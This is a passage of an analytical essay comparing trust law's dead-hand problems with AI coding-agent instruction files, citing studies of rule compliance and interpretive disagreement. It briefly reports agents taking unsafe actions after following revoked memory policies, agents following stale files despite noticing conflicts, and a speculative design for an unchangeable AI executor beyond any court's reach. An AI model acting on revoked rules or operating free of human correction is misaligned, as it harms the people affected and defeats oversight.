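Pennell and Weisbord's *Trust Alteration and the Dead Hand Paradox*, in the ACTEC Law Journal (2023), argues that the more specific a settlor's restrictions are, the less durable they tend to be, because a detailed term is more likely to become unworkable as circumstances change. In a review for Jotwell, Horton suggests that this will matter more as perpetual trusts age. The argument rests on legal analysis, not a count of trusts, but the cases above provide a rough test of it.

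| Term | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Franklin: loans to married craftsmen under 25 | Boston stopped after 95 years |
| Franklin: useful public works after a century | Carried out, though late in Boston |
| Girard: white boys only | Courts struck it down 120 years after the school opened |
| Girard: a school for poor children | Still in force |
| Bacon: a park for white people only | Courts struck it down after 46 years, and the park closed |
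| Buck: spend the money in Marin County | Still in force |
| Barnes: keep the collection in Merion | A court removed it after 82 years |
| Barnes: keep the pictures in his arrangement | Still in force |

A term's exposure to outside change seems to explain these results better than its specificity does, although specific terms are often more exposed. Most of the cases do fit the pattern of specific terms failing before general aims. Franklin's rules on borrowers failed while his vaguer wish for useful public works did not, and Girard's school outlasted his rule about who could attend. But the arrangement of the Barnes pictures, the most specific term in the table, has survived a change of building. It is easy to obey and depends on almost nothing outside the gallery. The Marin limit has lasted because the county always has charities that want the money, whereas Franklin's loans needed a supply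 of reliable young borrowers who had nowhere better to go.

Franklin's instruction lasted partly because almost any project could count as useful public works. That kind of durability is of little use to a settlor, because the term rules out so little. A settlor who wants a precise result has to accept a greater risk that the term will fail, or give someone the power to change it. These cases are also famous disputes, so they can't show how many detailed terms trustees follow for centuries without trouble.

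### The case against endowments, and the donors' reply

People objected to permanent gifts long before any of these cases reached court. In a passage that Hirsch and Wang quote, Adam Smith described giving people power over property after death as considerable, but "nothing" compared with extending that power "to the end of the world". The French economist Turgot made a fuller argument in a 1757 *Encyclopédie* article on foundations. He wrote that founders can't pass on their enthusiasm to the people who will run their institutions centuries later, and that even a well-run foundation will eventually serve a need that no longer exists. He concluded that governments should be free to change or abolish old foundations.

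John Stuart Mill agreed in part. In essays of 1833 and 1869, he argued that the state should respect a founder's instructions for as far ahead as a person can reasonably be expected to foresee, and should then be free to put the money to better use. But he valued endowments as a way to support unpopular ideas and experiments that neither governments nor customers would pay for. In *The Dead Hand* (1880), the English judge and reformer Arthur Hobhouse argued that the public shouldn't have to accept a gift on whatever terms the giver likes, and that some living person should always be able to adapt its use to current needs.

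Franklin's plan comes closest to what Mill wanted, because it ended on a fixed date and released the money. Bacon's park illustrates Hobhouse's point, because Macon accepted the park on Bacon's terms, spent public money on it for decades and then lost it because of those terms. The modern philosopher Lam (2019) goes further than any of these writers, arguing that no principled case for posthumous rights to wealth survives scrutiny.

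The usual reply is that people will give less if they expect courts to change their terms. Commentators raised this fear after the Buck petition and again after the Barnes ruling. It is plausible because many donors care about a particular cause rather than charity in general. Cook, Buck's lawyer, testified that he would not have recommended the San Francisco Foundation if he had known about its variance power. His testimony is direct evidence that such a power can affect where a gift goes, but he was a party to the dispute, and Buck might have given just as much through another trustee.

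There is much less evidence about the total amount that people give. Dale found many assertions that flexible rules discourage donors but knew of no data. He suggested checking whether giving had fallen in England after the Charities Act 1960 widened cy-près. Donors also have other reasons to give, including tax relief, and some might give more if they knew a court could change a plan that turned out badly. Community foundations evidently thought flexible rules could discourage donors. In November 1986, three months after the Buck ruling, their national organisation advertised for donors in the *New York Times Book Review*. The advertisement promised that a gift would live on for ever, "always carrying out the purpose you originally established", and did not mention variance powers.

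## How far the comparison between trusts and repository text holds

The parts of a trust match those of a repository roughly as follows.

| Trust | Repository | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Settlor | Whoever wrote the instruction | Other people can change it at any time |
| Trust instrument | Instruction file | It creates no legal duties |
| Trustee | Coding agent | It owns nothing and starts each session without memory |
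| Beneficiaries | People who depend on the software | They can't enforce the file |
| Court | Automatic checks | The maintainers usually write these too |

The weakest part of the comparison is between the agent and the trustee. A trustee chooses to accept the job and can lose money for doing it badly. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), which proposes designing chatbots as fiduciaries (people with a legal duty to act loyally for someone else), notes that human fiduciaries can face substantial penalties. A coding agent has no money to lose and won't remember a reprimand in its next session. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) warns against applying the law of human agents directly to software, and instead treats that law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet. Trust law is probably most useful to maintainers as the same kind of list.

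### Anyone can revoke the file

A settlor who can cancel a trust at any time has given up very little. The Uniform Trust Code therefore treats a revocable trust as "the functional equivalent of a will" (McCouch, 2018). Under the Maine Legislature's *§603. Settlor's powers; powers of withdrawal*, the trustee of a revocable trust owes its duties to the settlor alone. An instruction file looks like a trust of this kind, or something weaker, since anyone with editing rights can delete a line, no matter who wrote it. If so, maintainers, who can change the text themselves, may have little to learn from the long history of entails and perpetual trusts.

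Maintainers are allowed to revoke repository text, but that power means little if nobody uses it. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) found that four in ten files had only one modification event. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) borrows a distinction from economics between formal authority, the right to have your way, and real authority, the ability to get it in practice. A maintainer who finds an unexplained line has the formal authority to delete it but may lack the information to do so safely.

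Some trust statutes address a similar gap. Utah's version of the Maine rule applies only while the settlor "has capacity to revoke the trust", a condition that Maine's original statute included but its current one doesn't. Under Utah's rule, a settlor who develops severe dementia still formally holds the power to revoke, but the trustee no longer answers to the settlor alone. A maintainer who has forgotten why a line exists is in a similar but much milder position and, unlike the settlor, can delete the line, see what breaks and restore it from Git.

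A revocation also has to reach whoever is acting on the text. When the Maine Legislature adopted the Code, it protected trustees who keep following old terms because they don't know the settlor has changed them. An agent can also miss a change if its session loaded the file beforehand, or if it is working on a Git branch (a separate line of development) that still has the old version.

### No court hears the complaint

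An automatic check does part of a court's job, and in one respect does it better, because it can reject bad work before it harms anyone, without waiting for a complaint. But the people who write the file usually also control the checks, and software users who think an agent broke one of the file's rules have no independent body to complain to. Even beneficiaries of a revocable trust may have more recourse, since McCouch argues that they can sue over breaches the settlor neither knew of nor approved.

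Courts also fill in what a text leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with a robot that earns a reward for every box it carries across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward doesn't mention vases. A person with the same contract walks around the vase, knowing that the contract has implied terms and that courts and ordinary social norms would treat breaking the vase as a fault. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems will also need some way to consult norms outside their stated goals.

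They had in mind systems trained on a numerical reward. Current language models have learned a good deal about human norms from text, so they often supply implied terms without help. But they don't always supply the same ones. In Dhuri's experiment, only one of four agents decided that the company's rules required a key with each payment request, a question a court could have settled for all four.

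He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, measured this kind of disagreement. They adapted 56 rules from the written principles Anthropic has used to train Claude, and asked five open-weight models whether AI responses in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The researchers' measure of disagreement is entropy:

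D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

P(y) is the share of judges who reach verdict y. D is 0 if all five judges agree and about 0.97 if they split three to two.

He et al. then took the five most disputed rules and told every model to use the same method of interpretation. They tried twelve methods. One reads a rule narrowly, by its words, another reads it broadly, by its purpose, and the other ten come from more specific principles that judges use to interpret statutes. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models received no method. Guidance may help less with rules that were already clearer, and five models can agree on a bad reading.

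Models also differ in how literally they read a rule. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) had models judge customer-support conversations against written rules, including 36 cases in which the customer only hinted at facts that would trigger an exception. The share of verdicts that matched the literal reading ranged from 43% to 92% across models. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, it was 65% with English rules and 78% with Korean rules.

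Human judges disagree about texts as well. In *Evans v. Abney*, the majority and Justice Douglas drew opposite conclusions from the same will. But the majority's reading settled the case, and later courts could look it up. A repository has no comparable ruling unless a maintainer adds one to the file. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recommends combining general principles with decided examples. In an instruction file, that would mean recording how a rule applied in one or two hard cases. The proposal belongs to the field of legal alignment, which *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) defines as designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods.

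### Whom the agent works for

A trustee carries out a dead person's terms, while a coding agent works for its current user. Most writing on AI and fiduciary duty fits the coding agent's situation better. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that an AI agent should be loyal to its principal, the person it acts for, and treats it as a breach of loyalty when a company's secret system prompt works against the user. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that the developer who controls an AI assistant, not the assistant itself, owes fiduciary duties to the user. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, likewise start from the system operator's duties. None of these accounts includes a role for the person who wrote an old instruction.

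A trustee owes its duties to the beneficiaries, not to the dead settlor, though the settlor's words help determine what those duties require. An agent that follows a project's written conventions for the benefit of the present team is in a fairly similar position. The larger difference is how easily one person can set the terms aside. Even under the English rule in *Saunders v. Vautier*, beneficiaries can do so only if they all agree, whereas a developer can often override a project's conventions with one sentence in the chat.

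That is a problem when the file protects someone else. Suppose AGENTS.md forbids writing customers' card numbers to a log, and a developer who is debugging asks the agent to log them. The customers aren't in the conversation. A trustee with several beneficiaries has a duty of impartiality. Benthall and Shekman explain that favouritism can't influence how the trustee balances the beneficiaries' interests, though the duty doesn't require equal treatment. An instruction file imposes no such duty on the agent, so a team that cares about this rule should back it with a check that no developer can switch off alone.

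A file could instead name the duty, for example by telling the agent to act as a fiduciary for the program's customers. Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, argues that legal standards of this kind convey the spirit of an instruction better than a list of rules can. OpenAI's newest model at the time correctly answered 78% of questions about fiduciary duty drawn from American court opinions, compared with 27% for a model from 2020. Those models are now very old, and recognising disloyalty in a court case is easier than staying loyal under pressure from the person giving the orders.

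### Weeks instead of generations

Trust law developed to deal with changes over generations, but software can change in a week, so whoever writes an instruction file has to plan for much faster change than a settlor does. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* describes a project where one instruction file told agents to put new code in a folder that had moved, while a second file in the same repository already gave the new location.

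The gap is smaller if we count changes of trustee instead of years. An agent starting a new session is in effect a new trustee who knows only what it reads, and a busy project may go through more of them in a month than a trust does in a century. A misleading line in the repository can therefore do a lot of damage quickly.

Faster revision does change how people should write, however. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that parties sometimes leave a contract incomplete on purpose because they expect to learn more and renegotiate. Someone writing a will can't renegotiate later, so a long document that tries to anticipate everything may make sense. A maintainer can revise instructions the next week, so short ones with deliberate gaps are often better, provided someone does return to revise them.

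### Which legal devices have a counterpart

A line with a time limit might read, "Until 1 March 2027, don't edit the billing folder." Nobody seems to have tested whether agents stop following such a line on the right day. Agents can use dates, since those in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's replays compared a list of deadlines with the computer's clock.

The closest tests involve agent memory, where an entry often has no end date. *Invalidation Contracts for Cross-Episode Agent Memory* (2026) notes that when agents store successful calls to other programs for reuse, nothing records when those calls stop being valid. Marking an entry as expired doesn't solve the problem alone. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) loaded five memory systems with a revoked policy and its replacement. No system enforced the revocation in every case. Two returned both policies with the revoked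 one ranked first, and agents using those two systems took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The agents received only the policies' text, without the mark that one was invalid. An expiry date in an instruction file therefore has to be part of the instruction's text, unless the harness removes the line when it expires.

*Springdrift* (2026), a system for running agents over long periods, expires stored facts gradually by halving its confidence in them every 30 days. The tests covered the formula's mathematical properties, not whether agents worked better. Age is a poor guide to whether an instruction still applies. "Run the tests before you commit" may be good advice for ten years, while a freeze on the billing folder could end tomorrow. *StaleBench* (2026) found that timestamps usually helped a memory system rank the current version of a fact first, but not for the facts that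 change most, which are the ones that most need the help.

An event that the agent can check makes a better limit than a date, as in "Use print until every module has moved to logging." But adding a condition may weaken an instruction. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) added one rule to the instruction files of 86 tasks and varied only its wording. Like McMillan's, the rule required a tracking comment in every new or changed function. The table shows how often agents added the comment to every such function in a session.

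| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Add the comment…" | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% |
| The same, with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% |
| "If you add or modify a Python function, add…" | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% |
| "Never add or modify a Python function without…" | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% |

A fourth model almost never complied, whatever the wording. The conditional version required the same action as the plain one, yet all three models in the table followed it less often. Tsuchida and colleagues tried only one sentence of each type and didn't test "until", so models might follow a time limit more or less often.

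**Stated purposes.** An instruction with a purpose might read, "Store money as whole cents, because rounding errors once produced wrong invoices." In the same experiment, giving a reason did not change Opus's compliance, lowered Sonnet's and raised gpt-oss-120b's. But the rule plainly applied in every session, whereas in trust law a stated purpose matters most when circumstances change and someone has to decide whether a term still serves it. A comparable test for agents would be to tell one that the audit system behind the tracking comment no longer exists and see whether it stops adding the comment. Nobody appears to have run this test. The evidence that recorded reasons help is about maintainers pruning a file rather than agents following it.

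**A power to depart from the letter.** This has the best evidence of the four, from Xu and Wu's test of a sentence that gives existing code precedence. The sentence is cruder than cy-près or deviation because it always favours the code, whereas a court first looks at the settlor's purpose. Xu and Wu suggest that teams use the conflicts the agent lists to correct their files, which brings a person back into the decision, but only after the agent has written the code. An untested version closer to the legal doctrines would instruct the agent to follow whichever source better serves the rule's stated purpose, and to stop and ask if it can't tell.

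A trust can give a named person, such as a protector or trustee, the power to amend it. Similarly, a repository file might name an owner ("The payments team owns this section"), and GitHub can require the named owners to approve changes to particular files. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* found that maintainers mostly add ownership instructions rather than remove them, but it didn't test whether a named owner keeps a file more accurate. Chakrabarti found that people delete their own lines more readily than other people's, which is mildly encouraging, but having an owner could also discourage everyone else from fixing an obvious mistake. Naming a team is safer than naming a person, who may leave. Trust law handles a departure by replacing the trustee.

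### A will that nobody can change

Hu and Long (2026), in *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, imagine a text that escapes nearly all the objections above. Their project is a speculative design, a detailed proposal meant to show how people would respond to a possible future. People can draft wills on a working website, but no agent ever carries them out. If one did, the process would go as follows:

1. A living person drafts the will in a long interview with an AI, rehearses it in a simulation and revises it as often as they like.
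2. Witnesses or official records establish that the person has died. Anyone can challenge this for a set period, and any authenticated sign of life from the person stops the process.
3. The will becomes unchangeable. An AI agent takes control of the money and carries out the will, with no human executor. It runs on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can alter.
4. The agent spends no more than the money earns, so it could continue indefinitely. Only a method that the person approved in advance, such as a vote by descendants or a court's certificate, can end it.

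Nobody can revoke this will, and the agent works only for the will's author. Hu and Long doubt that this is an improvement. They write that "trust was the safety valve", because trustees could use their judgement, courts could adapt old terms, and executors could refuse. Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts, and we have *The Trial* because Brod didn't. Hu and Long write that a faithful agent would have burned them.

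Catanzaro, writing in a Fordham law journal, sees AI systems that enforce dead people's wishes as a reason to reconsider the weakening of the rule against perpetuities. But a legal limit works only if a court can reach the property, and Hu and Long's design is meant to prevent that. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a related piece of design fiction, instead imagines rules for inheriting agents whose owners have died, because oversight of an agent normally depends on an owner who answers for it.

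The features that make an instruction file a poor trust therefore also provide some protection, because a maintainer can delete a harmful line and a developer can tell the agent to ignore it. The agent is a less dependable safeguard. Claude Code usually reported the conflicts in Xu and Wu's stale files but followed the files anyway, whereas Brod refused to burn Kafka's manuscripts.

A will that can't be edited could still have different effects over time, because Hu and Long let the agent move to newer models. They list as an unsolved problem the risk that later models will interpret the fixed text differently. One participant wanted the agent to maintain their social media photos forever, with the instruction "If a picture of me is bad, fix it." Which pictures count as bad in 40 years would depend on the model interpreting the instruction, and the participant couldn't correct that interpretation.
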